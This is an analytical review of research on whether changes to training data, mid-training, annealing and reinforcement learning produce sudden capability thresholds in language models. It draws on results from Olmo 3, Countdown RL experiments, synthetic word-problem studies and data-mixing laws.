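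Better methods of extracting text from web pages can greatly increase the supply of one kind of data. Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC-Math*, found that standard extraction tools often deleted or garbled equations and flattened the layout of code. They processed the pages again with a text-based browser and had a language model clean up the results. This produced 133 billion tokens of mathematical text. The highest-quality portion, 52 billion tokens, was 5.5 times the size of the best earlier open dataset of that standard. For a developer that had relied on the earlier dataset, this increase would be enough to cross a transition of width 3 in one step, even though 133 billion tokens is under 1% of a 20-trillion-token corpus. The text also contained code that earlier tools had lost, and models trained on it improved at programming as well as mathematics.

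Synthetic exercises can add new tasks in even more concentrated form. NVIDIA's legal data for Nemotron 3 Ultra include questions about which lawsuits belong in federal court, made by filling templates with random names, states and types of claim. Another set asks what role a paragraph plays in a court decision, with examples balanced across seven roles. These sets are close to the uniform data that could make several skills appear together, though NVIDIA also had a model rephrase the template questions to vary them. When NVIDIA added the legal data late in a smaller model's training, the model's average score on over 100 legal tasks rose from 64.6 to 74.7. That average doesn't show whether the model gained any skill it had previously lacked.

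A dataset can grow without covering more tasks. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on records of AI agents carrying out tasks. Collecting more attempts at the same tasks helped only up to a limit, which they attribute to a lack of variety, while generating new task descriptions continued to help as the dataset grew. The number of original sources hardly mattered at the larger sizes. These results are for fine-tuning, not pretraining, but they suggest that developers who want new skills from synthetic data should measure its size in distinct tasks rather than tokens.

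Agent records may be the pretraining data most likely to add a set of new skills. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a substantial increase in the share of tool-use records and whole software projects in a corpus of 8.2 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek added agent data during mid-training. Few web pages record every command, error and correction in a long piece of work, so even a modest amount of this material could multiply the examples a model sees. It also trains abilities that can fail if one step is missing, which are the abilities most likely to appear abruptly.

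## Does a late phase of curated data produce jumps?

Developers often save agent records and other specialised data for mid-training, the phase after general pretraining. The data mixture then changes in a single step, and some scores rise very quickly. Ettinger and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 averaged 23.5 on a group of maths tests before mid-training and 59.8 after it, although the phase added only 100 billion tokens to the 5.9 trillion the model had already processed. If data-driven thresholds are common in ordinary development, they should appear during mid-training.

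### Lowering the learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each change that training makes to the model's parameters. Developers usually raise it from zero over the first steps, keep it fairly high for most of pretraining, then anneal it, which means lowering it towards zero. Mid-training combines annealing with a change of data.

An example with a single parameter, θ, illustrates why the two go together. Suppose its best value is the average of the data, and training applies this rule after each example x:

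θ ← θ + η(x − θ)

Here η is the learning rate. If η stays at 0.01, θ never settles, because every new example pulls it slightly off the average. Its typical error stays at about 7% of the spread of the data. Lowering η lets the pulls from different examples cancel out.

Each later step also multiplies the influence of an earlier example by 1 − η. If 100 curated examples are followed by 1,000 more steps with η at 0.01, they contribute less than 0.003% of the final value. They contribute about 39% if they come last, while η falls steadily from 0.01 to zero. A real network forgets far less, since texts on different subjects partly affect different parameters, but recent data still has more influence. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier findings that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

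Annealing improves a model even without new data. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025), a study of models that learn by filling in masked words, reports that annealing lowered the loss by a nearly constant 2.45%. Hoffmann's formula predicts that doubling Chinchilla's training data would lower its loss by about 1.5%. A checkpoint saved before annealing therefore understates what the model has learned, and comparing scores before and after mid-training overstates the effect of the new data.

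The details vary between developers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mid-training stage on 850 billion tokens, followed by a stage on 100 billion tokens with much longer inputs. At the start of each stage, the developers raised the learning rate from zero to 5% of its pretraining maximum, then lowered it following the last part of the pretraining schedule. They chose 5% after trials, to balance learning the new data against forgetting the old.

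### What goes into the mixture

*Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveys the data mixtures that developers have disclosed for this phase. Most contain carefully filtered web pages, code, mathematics, and questions with answers, and many include synthetic textbooks or worked reasoning. The phase ranges from 20 billion tokens for MiniCPM, a small model, to about a trillion for SmolLM2.

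Olmo 3's mixture of 100 billion tokens was about 28% web pages, 20% code, 19% synthetic mathematics, 14% synthetic questions and answers, 8% reasoning traces, 6% instructions with responses, and 5% scientific documents. Its developers kept the web pages partly to avoid moving too far from the pretraining data.

Mid-training can raise a source's mixing ratio far above its share of the whole corpus. SmolLM2 had no separate mathematics source in its first 6 trillion tokens. Mathematics then made up 5% and 10% of the next two stages, and 14% of the annealing phase. Gu and colleagues found in experiments that a model learned almost nothing from a source below a critical mixing ratio, however long it trained. A model could therefore learn almost nothing from a source until mid-training raises its ratio above that threshold, though no developer seems to have tested whether this explains the gains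 from mid-training.

### Short trial anneals

To choose their mixture, Ettinger and colleagues ran many small experiments they call microanneals. In the standard design, they annealed a model on 5 billion tokens from a candidate dataset and 5 billion tokens of web text. They compared this model with one annealed on 10 billion tokens of web text alone.

The gains in mathematics were large. SwallowMath is a collection of mathematical web pages rewritten by a language model. In a trial with 3.6 billion tokens of it, scores rose by 16.0 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 24.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. However, Ettinger and colleagues measured these gains against the model before the trial, so they also include the effects of annealing and of the extra web text.

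One trial of synthetic reasoning data avoids this problem because it included a control run that used only web data. Each run used 5 billion tokens. The model trained with the reasoning data scored 26.8% on GSM8K, against 18.4% for the control, and 19.5% on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, against 7.9%. It did slightly worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects (53.7% against 55.2%).

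The content of the data mattered at least as much as the amount. A maths dataset that the developers built for OLMo 2 with GSM8K in mind raised the GSM8K score by 38.2 points but the MATH score by only 10.4. Another dataset raised the MATH score by 13.2 points with less than a quarter as many tokens. It consisted of 1.14 billion tokens of new problems modelled on the MATH training set, with solutions.

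Ettinger and colleagues also compared full-length runs of 100 billion tokens with different mixtures. The model trained without code, mathematics and reasoning traces scored 0.1 on tests of filling in a missing section of code, while the model trained on the final mixture scored 31.7. Both runs used the same starting model and number of tokens, so the difference in data caused the ability to appear. The comparison doesn't give a transition width, because nobody tested small amounts of code. The tests also use an unusual layout, which appeared in half of the documents in the final mixture's 10 billion tokens of code.

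### Larger models also gain

A result from Meta suggests that the benefit may disappear in large models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that annealing on the training problems for GSM8K and MATH improved an 8-billion-parameter model by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but the improvement in the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible. The developers concluded that their largest model could already reason well enough without these examples. It may also have had little room to improve on GSM8K.

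Later results don't support a general rule that large models stop benefiting from late training phases. Ettinger and colleagues collected scores for several open model families before and after these phases. The table gives the average maths score and what share of the gap to a perfect score the phases closed.

| Model family | Smaller model | Gap closed | Larger model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
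| OLMo 2 | 7B: 12.7 to 41.7 | 33% | 32B: 33.2 to 53.9 | 31% |
| Marin | 8B: 11.2 to 40.5 | 33% | 32B: 25.8 to 49.3 | 32% |
| Apertus | 8B: 19.2 to 29.3 | 13% | 70B: 34.2 to 40.6 | 10% |
| Olmo 3 | 7B: 23.5 to 59.8 | 47% | 32B: 48.4 to 69.7 | 41% |

The larger models gained fewer points, mostly because they started with higher scores. Within each family, the late phases closed a similar share of the gap at both sizes, but that share varied much more between families. Data and training method therefore seem to matter more than model size, at least up to 70 billion parameters.

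K2 V2, another model with 70 billion parameters, improved unevenly over four late stages. Its maths score rose from 46.1 to 60.1 over the first 1.7 trillion tokens, then by only 0.8 points over the next 600 billion. The third stage added 8.6 points in about 200 billion tokens. The number of tokens doesn't explain this pattern.

A short anneal may also have little effect outside a few subjects. *Covenant-72B* (2026) gives results for a 72-billion-parameter model before and after annealing on 14.2 billion tokens. The model's MMLU score rose from 62.5% to 67.1%, but its scores on six other tests, mostly of common sense and simple science, changed by less than one point. The comparison didn't include mathematics or code, where the other models gained most.

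### A threshold or a steady response?

A fast rise in a score doesn't necessarily mean there is a threshold. If each additional billion tokens of mathematics raises the score by a few points, 10 billion tokens can raise it a lot without the ability appearing over any narrow range of data. To tell a steady rise from a threshold, we need results from several different amounts of data.

Steerling-8B's mathematics score jumped in three of four trials with different data mixtures. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes this 8-billion-parameter model, which fills in masked words instead of predicting one token after another. Each trial started from the same pretrained checkpoint and ran for 10 billion tokens. The score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, was 14.0% before the trials. It rose to 32.8% in the two mixtures with about 2 billion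 tokens of mathematics, and to 44.1% in the one with 5 billion. It fell to 8.6% in a mixture of code alone, so a new phase of training was not enough by itself to raise the score.

The first 2 billion tokens of mathematics added about 9 points per billion, and the next 3 billion added about 4 points per billion. A threshold between these doses would have produced the opposite pattern, with a small gain at first and a larger one later. In the simplest curve with diminishing returns, each extra token closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to the curve's maximum. This curve always has a transition width of 22, far above the width of 3 that would make a capability seem sudden. When fitted to these scores, it levels off at about 50%. Three scores can't establish the shape of a curve, and the amounts of other data also differed, but these results don't suggest a threshold.

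The mixture with the most mathematics scored lower on MMLU than the mixture the developers chose (37.6% compared with 41.6%), and its HumanEval score fell from 4.9% to 3.7%. The final run used the chosen mixture for 150 billion tokens, including about 16 billion of mathematics, some of it repeated. Its GSM8K score reached 44.4%, almost the same as the score from 5 billion tokens in the maths-heavy trial.

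Madsen and colleagues also changed how many words they masked during mid-training. A separate comparison indicates that masking greatly affects the MMLU score, which fell below its pretrained level with heavier masking. The GSM8K score was slightly higher with heavier masking, so the change in masking doesn't explain its improvement.

The results for code are similar, but they cover only two amounts of data. In the Olmo 3 trials, 5 billion tokens of rewritten Python code raised HumanEval scores by 5.0 points, and 12.5 billion raised them by 13.5. The gain was roughly proportional to the amount of data, although HumanEval has only 164 problems, so 5 points is about eight problems.

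The best candidate for a threshold comes from *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), which describes mid-training on software-engineering data for up to 500 billion tokens. In one test, the model had to rebuild files exactly. It rebuilt none before mid-training, 21.5% after 100 billion tokens, and 26.8% after 500 billion.

Most of the rise came within the first 100 billion tokens, where there were no measurements. If the score rose in a straight line up to 100 billion tokens, and in another from 100 to 500 billion, the transition width would be about 24. If the score stayed at zero for 90 billion tokens and then rose sharply, the width would be about 3. Scoring by exact match could also hide partial progress. Testing more checkpoints from the first 100 billion tokens would show how quickly the score rose, and would take fairly little compute.

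Most of the evidence therefore suggests that capabilities improve quickly but gradually as curated data is added, rather than jumping at a threshold. Developers would see a gradual improvement in trials with less curated data, but they might miss a threshold.

### Large gains in ZGCM-1

*ZGCM-1* (2026) reports some of the largest gains across a mid-training phase. Its open model has 7.4 billion parameters and went through 4.2 trillion tokens of general pretraining, then 600 billion tokens of mid-training. The developers briefly fine-tuned the checkpoint from the end of pretraining and five later ones on the same set of instructions and answers, then tested them. Scores rose from 35.83% to 74.12% on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and from 43.29% to 73.78% on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval.

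Direct tests of 54 earlier checkpoints had indicated much slower progress near the end of pretraining. Over the last 1.7 trillion tokens of that phase, scores rose by about 2 points on GSM8K and less than 3 on MMLU, though HumanEval scores still rose by 7. The change of data in mid-training therefore seems to have restarted progress in areas where training on more of the earlier data mixture added little.

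However, the fine-tuning makes the size of the gain uncertain. The final checkpoint had three passes over the fine-tuning data, while the others had two. The developers acknowledge that this prevents a strict comparison, and that scores didn't rise at every checkpoint. In a separate experiment, filtering the fine-tuning data changed the HumanEval+ score by almost 9 points, so the score is sensitive to fine-tuning details.

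On MMLU, the fine-tuned checkpoint from the end of pretraining scored only 44.17%, although direct tests at about the same stage had averaged 59.52%. The two tests used different question sets and methods, but the gap suggests that the score after brief fine-tuning understated what the model could already do. Some of the later rise to 72.63% may then have come from the model becoming easier to fine-tune, since the mid-training data included many instructions and answers.

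### Could the gain be familiarity with the test?

A model can have learned the answer to a question and still fail to give it in the form the test requires. Mid-training data often resemble test questions, so a higher score may partly reflect training on the format.

Formatting can produce changes of this size. Ettinger and colleagues added special markers for the start and end of each message in a conversation to some instruction data. The model then produced these markers in its answers, which the scoring software couldn't read, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.43% to zero. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.02%.

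*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a similar case at Baidu. After further pretraining, a model's score on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, fell from about 47 to 25. The model often gave the right answer but then kept writing, because training had stopped teaching it where a text ends. Correcting this raised the score to 66 without any change to the data. Someone who saw only the scores could have mistaken the rise for a sudden gain in reasoning.

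Memorised test questions are a separate concern. Ettinger and colleagues removed leaked test questions from their data and compared this run with an otherwise identical one that kept them. The leaked questions had inflated some scores but not others. The GSM8K score was higher without them, even though the entire test had leaked into the data. The developers of Marin had seen the same thing, and Ettinger and colleagues repeat their explanation that the leaked questions were in a different format from the test.

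### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024), the most thorough study of this objection, compares 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. It divides them into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers were starting to describe practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. At the same training compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

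They then fine-tuned every model on the same task data. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, or 30 million tokens. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 maths problems, or 200 million tokens. Afterwards, the difference between newer and older models was small and no longer statistically significant. The older models had gained much more than the newer ones, and some that had been guessing improved by more than ten points.

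Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created the gap deliberately. They fine-tuned a copy of each older model on the task data, which gave the copy an advantage over the original much like that of the newer models. The advantage disappeared when they fine-tuned both the original and the copy on more of the same data.

Changing the form of the questions had the same effect. On two tests of science and common sense, newer models had no advantage when the score depended on which full answer a model gave the highest probability. They had a large advantage when the same questions listed the options as A, B, C and D. On MMLU, their advantage disappeared when the questions no longer listed the options. The newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions and didn't necessarily have more knowledge.

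Practice also changed when abilities seemed to emerge. Without it, older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 10²² operations of training compute. After 64,000 practice questions, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, or 17 times less compute. This threshold fell gradually as the number of questions grew. With practice, training compute also explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), which describes related experiments on checkpoints of 3-, 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, also found that emergence moved to smaller scales with more fine-tuning.

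### What remains after the correction

After all models received the same task training, scores still rose with training compute, so the correction leaves a large role for general pretraining. It reduced the progress since November 2023 in the best score at each level of compute to about a sixth. These results support the recommendation in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) to give every model the same task training before testing it.

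The correction also removes more than the effect of familiarity with a format, because fine-tuning on 600,000 maths problems can teach methods of solving them. The GSM8K result therefore shows that older models could catch up with relatively little data, not that newer models had gained only test-taking skills. This suggests that a model that scores no better than chance may need only a little more training to gain a useful ability, so a small amount of data could produce a sudden capability.

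*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* tests mid-training more directly by giving the original model and its later checkpoints the same full fine-tuning. After 500 billion tokens of mid-training, the fine-tuned model solved 3.8 percentage points more problems than the fine-tuned original on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. On a version covering several programming languages, the gain was 7.0 points. Most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified had appeared by 100 billion tokens, while the gain on the multi-language version was still growing at 500 billion.

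These gains are real but much smaller than the 38 points that ZGCM-1 gained on MATH-500. The comparison is loose because the models and tests differ. ZGCM-1's fine-tuning was also brief, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that putting models on an equal footing generally takes a lot of fine-tuning. Some of ZGCM-1's advantage might disappear with more fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues report a gain that is harder to attribute to format. Before mid-training on selected problems, their model solved none of the 30 problems from the 2026 AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, in 128 attempts at each. It solved 2 of the 30 from 2025, so it could already give answers in the required form. The researchers identified combinations of operations that the model handled badly, such as counting while keeping track of constraints, and trained it on synthetic problems that used them.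 It then solved 8 of the 30 from each year, while its performance in general subjects hardly changed.

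## Must pretraining contain reasoning before reinforcement learning can help?

Changing the pretraining data may barely change a model's test scores but still determine how much the model later gains from reinforcement learning (RL). RL on checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems, reinforces only the attempts that a program marks as correct, so the model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn much. More reasoning in the pretraining data could help the model get its first correct answers.

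### Learning from rare successes

In GRPO, a common RL method, the model attempts each question several times, and training compares the attempts with one another. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula for how much weight an attempt gets:

A = (r − r̄)/(σ + ε)

Here r is the attempt's reward (1 if right, 0 if wrong), r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards for that question, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, it gets a weight of about 3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26, so training makes the successful solution more likely. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

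With a success rate of p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to batches of 128 questions.

| Success rate | Chance of any success in 16 attempts | Questions per batch with a success | Chance of any success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 2 | 23% |
| 1% | 15% | 19 | 92% |
| 5% | 56% | 72 | almost 100% |
| 20% | 97% | 124 | almost 100% |

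A modest improvement in the base model (the model before RL) can move it from the first row to the third. If a problem has ten steps and errors are independent, raising the reliability of each step from 50% to 74% raises the success rate from 0.1% to 5%.

Two useful questions per batch are far fewer than 72, but they aren't none, so rare successes alone would only slow learning down. A threshold can arise because each success makes the next one more likely. Take the simplest case, a single problem and a single adjustable number that sets the log-odds of success. Basic RL then raises the success rate at a speed of

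dp/dt = c × p²(1 − p)²

where c is a constant. One factor of p is there because rewards arrive in proportion to p, and the other because an update of a given size barely changes the probability of something rare. A model that starts at 0.1% takes about 40 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 5%. If the training budget is just enough to take a model from 1% to 10%, the same budget would take a model from 1.35% to 90%. That is a transition width of 1.35 in the starting success rate, which is extremely sharp.

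Progress in real training should be much less abrupt. Training sets contain problems of varying difficulty, and practice on the easy ones usually helps with the hard ones. A developer can also train for longer, allow more attempts per question or begin with easier tasks. A small difference in pretraining data is most likely to determine whether RL works when the skill is narrow, has no easier version to practise on, and gets only a short RL run.

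### Two models with similar starting scores

In the game Countdown, the player combines a set of numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two base models the same RL training on this game, with 250 steps and four attempts per problem. The models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, each have about 3 billion parameters. Both started with similarly low scores. After about 30 steps, Qwen began to write longer answers and improve quickly. It finished at about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

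Before RL, Qwen was more likely than Llama to check its work, abandon a failing approach, set subgoals and reason backwards from the target. Llama rarely did these things. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 seldom abandoned a failing approach, so a larger model doesn't necessarily do this often. RL can only strengthen behaviour that occurs in some successful attempts.

To test this explanation, Gandhi and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that another model had written to show these habits. The same RL training then brought Llama up to Qwen's level. Solutions with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones if they showed the same habits. Filler text of the same length didn't help, and Llama stayed at 30–35%. The habits in the examples therefore mattered more than their correctness or length.

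The researchers got the same result by changing the pretraining data. They sorted web pages about mathematics into those that showed the four habits and those that hardly did, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both groups as questions, thoughts and answers. They then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other. After RL, the model trained on the first group did about as well as Qwen, while the model trained on the second improved only a little. Both datasets had the same format and size and were rewritten by the same model, so the difference must come from their content. For comparison, Olmo 3's mid-training used about 12,000 times as many tokens.

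This is the clearest evidence that a tiny change in data can have a large, delayed effect. It doesn't establish a threshold, since there were only two levels of exposure and the unmodified Llama still learned something. It also covers only one game and small models. But the starting scores of Qwen and Llama didn't predict how far apart they would end up, so how much a model gains from RL depends on more than its success rate beforehand.

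### How much exposure is enough?

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) varied the exposure directly in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems. Most of the problems were about animals in zoos and took between 2 and 20 arithmetic operations. A small share were about teachers in schools and took only two. They then used RL to train the models on equal numbers of zoo and school problems, both with 2 to 20 operations.

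The measure was pass@128, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. An attempt counted only if every intermediate step was right, which rules out lucky guesses. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to teach the models to solve longer ones, but at 1% it worked even for problems with 20 operations.

Because model size and the number of tokens stayed the same, this threshold for what a model can learn from RL comes from the data. Zhang and colleagues tested nothing between 0.1% and 1%, so the threshold lies somewhere in that tenfold range, and the transition could be very sharp or fairly gradual.

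The required share also depends on what the examples contain. In another experiment, the school problems covered the full range from 2 to 20 operations, and a 0.1% share was enough for the models to do well on school problems after RL on zoo problems alone. A few examples covering the full range can apparently replace many simple ones. Because every corpus had 10 billion tokens, the experiment doesn't show whether the share or the absolute number of examples matters. In a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 20 billion tokens, twice as much as these models saw in total.

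Exposure during pretraining was not always enough either. When two-operation school problems made up 1% of the pretraining data, RL did little to improve performance on school problems if they made up 1% or less of the RL data. When they made up 10% of the RL data, pass@128 rose by more than 76 points. If the same holds for larger models, a change to pretraining could have no visible effect until a developer adds the right RL tasks, perhaps several months later.

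### Results with larger models and natural text

Qwen and Llama also respond differently to RL on mathematics. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that during RL, Llama-3.2-3B tended to write an answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit. Mid-training on 20 billion tokens of carefully cleaned mathematical web pages led to much better results from RL. The same amount of a different mathematical corpus helped very little, and the repetition continued.

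Wang and colleagues then mid-trained Llama on 220 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, with worked reasoning in the last 20 billion. After RL, the best 3-billion-parameter version performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B. Long worked solutions made RL unstable, so they also had to change the prompt and raise the limit on answer length in stages.

In a separate run, RL started from checkpoints at 20, 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training. The results improved with each increase in data. These three checkpoints can't rule out a threshold below 20 billion tokens, but above 20 billion the benefit of more data seems fairly steady.

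In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of including reasoning data from the start of pretraining. They trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. One model was trained only on general data, which already included mathematics and code. For the others, questions with worked answers replaced 20% of that data. After the same fine-tuning and RL, the general model averaged 37.9% on eight tests, while one of the models given reasoning data averaged 56.7%. The difference was largest on the 2024 AIME, where they scored 12.3% and 45.2%.

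Doubling the fine-tuning data raised the general model's average after fine-tuning to 34.0%, still below the 37.3% of the weakest model pretrained with reasoning data. Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can't make up for a weak foundation. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the other models had seen 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining, and doubling a fine-tuning set of 4.8 million examples may not come close to matching that. The general model also learned from RL. Its lower scores show a large advantage for early reasoning data, but the experiment tested only two levels, 0% and 20%, so it can't show whether there is a threshold.

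Adding reasoning to ordinary text has a similar effect. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) had a large model insert short "thoughts" into web pages and mathematical texts, such as explanations of why one line of a derivation follows from another. They mid-trained the much smaller Llama3-8B on this text, then trained it with RL on mathematics problems.

| Training of Llama3-8B | Average before RL on mathematics | Average after it |
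|---|---|---|
| No mid-training | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 10.5 billion tokens of unaltered text | 10.0% | 16.5% |
| 10.5 billion tokens with inserted thoughts | 22.2% | 34.8% |
| 11 billion tokens, including RL to improve the thoughts | 33.9% | 38.4% |

RL on mathematics added about 7 points to the original model's score and 13 to that of the model trained on inserted thoughts. Training on the thoughts therefore improved the model and also helped it gain more from RL. Some of this improvement must come from simply imitating a stronger model. The method's effect also depends on the starting model. Qwen3-8B, which already scored 91% on GSM8K, fell to 64% after training on the inserted thoughts and recovered to 89% only after RL on similar text.

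Developers have already been adding more reasoning data to pretraining. The survey by Mo and colleagues describes a second pretraining stage for Qwen3, with 5 trillion tokens and a higher proportion of reasoning, code and synthetic data. General mathematical reasoning is therefore unlikely to be near a threshold in current frontier models. An unusual skill might be near one if few texts show how to carry it out. The controlled experiments above used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so these conclusions about the largest models are extrapolations.

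### Does RL create abilities or bring them out?

Researchers disagree about whether RL can teach a model to solve problems it previously could not. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the sceptical case in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, giving each model up to hundreds of attempts per problem. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given enough attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

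Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read a base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K questions it had answered correctly, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also found that the base models could already produce the RL-trained models' solutions. They conclude that current RL makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose some of the rarer ones. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could add new patterns of reasoning.

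Cai and colleagues replied with a method that extended the range of problems that models could solve. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved only after many attempts, or failed to solve in 256. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, then used RL on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. However, the teacher's solutions may have supplied the new ideas, which would fit the sceptics' view.

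The word-problem experiments are a better test, because no teacher takes part in RL and the researchers know everything the model has seen. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems with 2 to 10 operations. RL didn't improve pass@128 on problems of that length, as the sceptics would expect. But RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, also improved results on problems with 15 to 20, which the base model almost never solved in 128 attempts. The largest gain in pass@128 outside the pretraining range was 42 points. When RL started directly on problems with 17 to 20 operations, rewards hardly rose, as expected if nearly all attempts fail.

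Both findings can be right. Mathematics and programming tests mostly contain kinds of problems that pretraining has already covered, which leaves little for RL to add beyond reliability. RL seems able to build longer solutions from familiar steps if the training problems are only slightly too hard. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that longer training and better exploration might produce new abilities. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so one can always describe RL as raising the probability of text the model could already produce. But for a user, a rise from one success in a million attempts to one in two is a new ability.

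If RL only brings out what the base model can already do, any data-driven threshold must lie in the training before RL. Evaluators could find it by sampling many attempts at each problem, before RL makes the ability visible to users. For example, a model with a 1% success rate on each problem looks almost useless on a single try but solves about 92% of the problems when given 256 tries at each.

If RL can combine known steps into new solutions, the pretraining data only need to cover the steps. Less data might then be enough, and even hundreds of attempts by the base model might give no sign of the capability that RL would produce. The 1% of school problems had only two operations each, but they enabled RL to teach the models to solve problems with 20. Both views still imply that RL will fail if essential steps are missing, so there could be a threshold under either view, but they differ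 on how early someone could detect it.

### What tests of the base model can miss

An ability can be easy to elicit from a base model even when no test of the model has shown it. Sometimes the test format hides the ability, as in some of the mid-training results. Tan and colleagues measured 1.2% on GSM8K for Llama3-8B before any further training, while Wang and colleagues measured 55% for Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model, with eight worked examples in the prompt.

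Better prompts wouldn't solve the whole problem, because two models can do equally well before further training and respond to it differently. Akter and colleagues added a small, high-quality set to a large collection of reasoning data, and the average score after pretraining stayed at 64.1%. After identical fine-tuning, the model that had seen the extra set scored 51.0%, compared with 46.7% for the model that hadn't. Similarly, the Llama checkpoints at 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training had comparable scores, but the later one did better after reinforcement learning.

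Base scores can even wrongly predict how models will rank after RL. Wang and colleagues trained three versions of their 3-billion-parameter model on long worked solutions, short ones or both. The version trained on long solutions had the lowest average score before RL but the highest after it, and did particularly well on hard problems.

Sampling more attempts helps, but many are needed when successes are rare. To be 95% confident that a model's success rate on a problem is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts with no successes. Even then, the model might learn to solve the problem after RL on slightly easier ones. A short trial of RL or fine-tuning on related tasks would more directly test how close the model is to having the ability.

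## Can small trial runs predict what a data change will do at scale?

Training a full-size model on every possible data mixture would cost too much, so developers compare mixtures using small, cheap training runs called proxy runs. If proxy runs could reveal data-driven thresholds, a laboratory would know about a new ability before paying for the large model. Developers can use these runs to choose fairly well between broad mixtures, but a small model may learn nothing from data that a large one would learn well.

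### From small runs to a mixture

In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the method they developed for Olmo 3. They train a set of small models on different data mixtures, fit a formula that predicts test results from the mixing ratios, and search for the ratios with the best predicted results. They then test those ratios on a model with 1 billion parameters. They recommend at least 3(m + 1) small runs for m sources, so 24 sources need 75 runs. With 30 million parameters and 3 billion tokens each, those runs would together use about 7% of the compute needed to train the larger model once on 100 billion tokens.

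Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed one of the most widely used formulas:

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼrⱼ)

Here Lᵢ is the loss on text from source i, and rⱼ is the mixing ratio of source j. The other numbers come from fitting the formula to the small runs. Changing the mixture cannot reduce the loss below cᵢ, and tᵢⱼ is negative if source j helps the model predict source i.

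Suppose a corpus contains only code and web text, and a developer trains three proxy models:

| Share of code | Loss on code | Loss on web text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.80 | 2.90 | 2.35 |
| 30% | 1.40 | 3.00 | 2.20 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 3.20 | 2.20 |

The loss on code falls by 0.40 and then by 0.20, so each extra 20 points of code halves the distance to a floor of 1.00. The loss on web text rises by 0.10 and then by 0.20, so its distance above a floor of 2.80 doubles each time. With r as the share of code, the fitted curves are:

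code loss = 1.00 + 1.13e^(−3.47r)

web loss = 2.80 + 0.07e^(3.47r)

If both kinds of text matter equally, the best mixture has 40% code, which none of the runs used. Its predicted average loss is 2.18.

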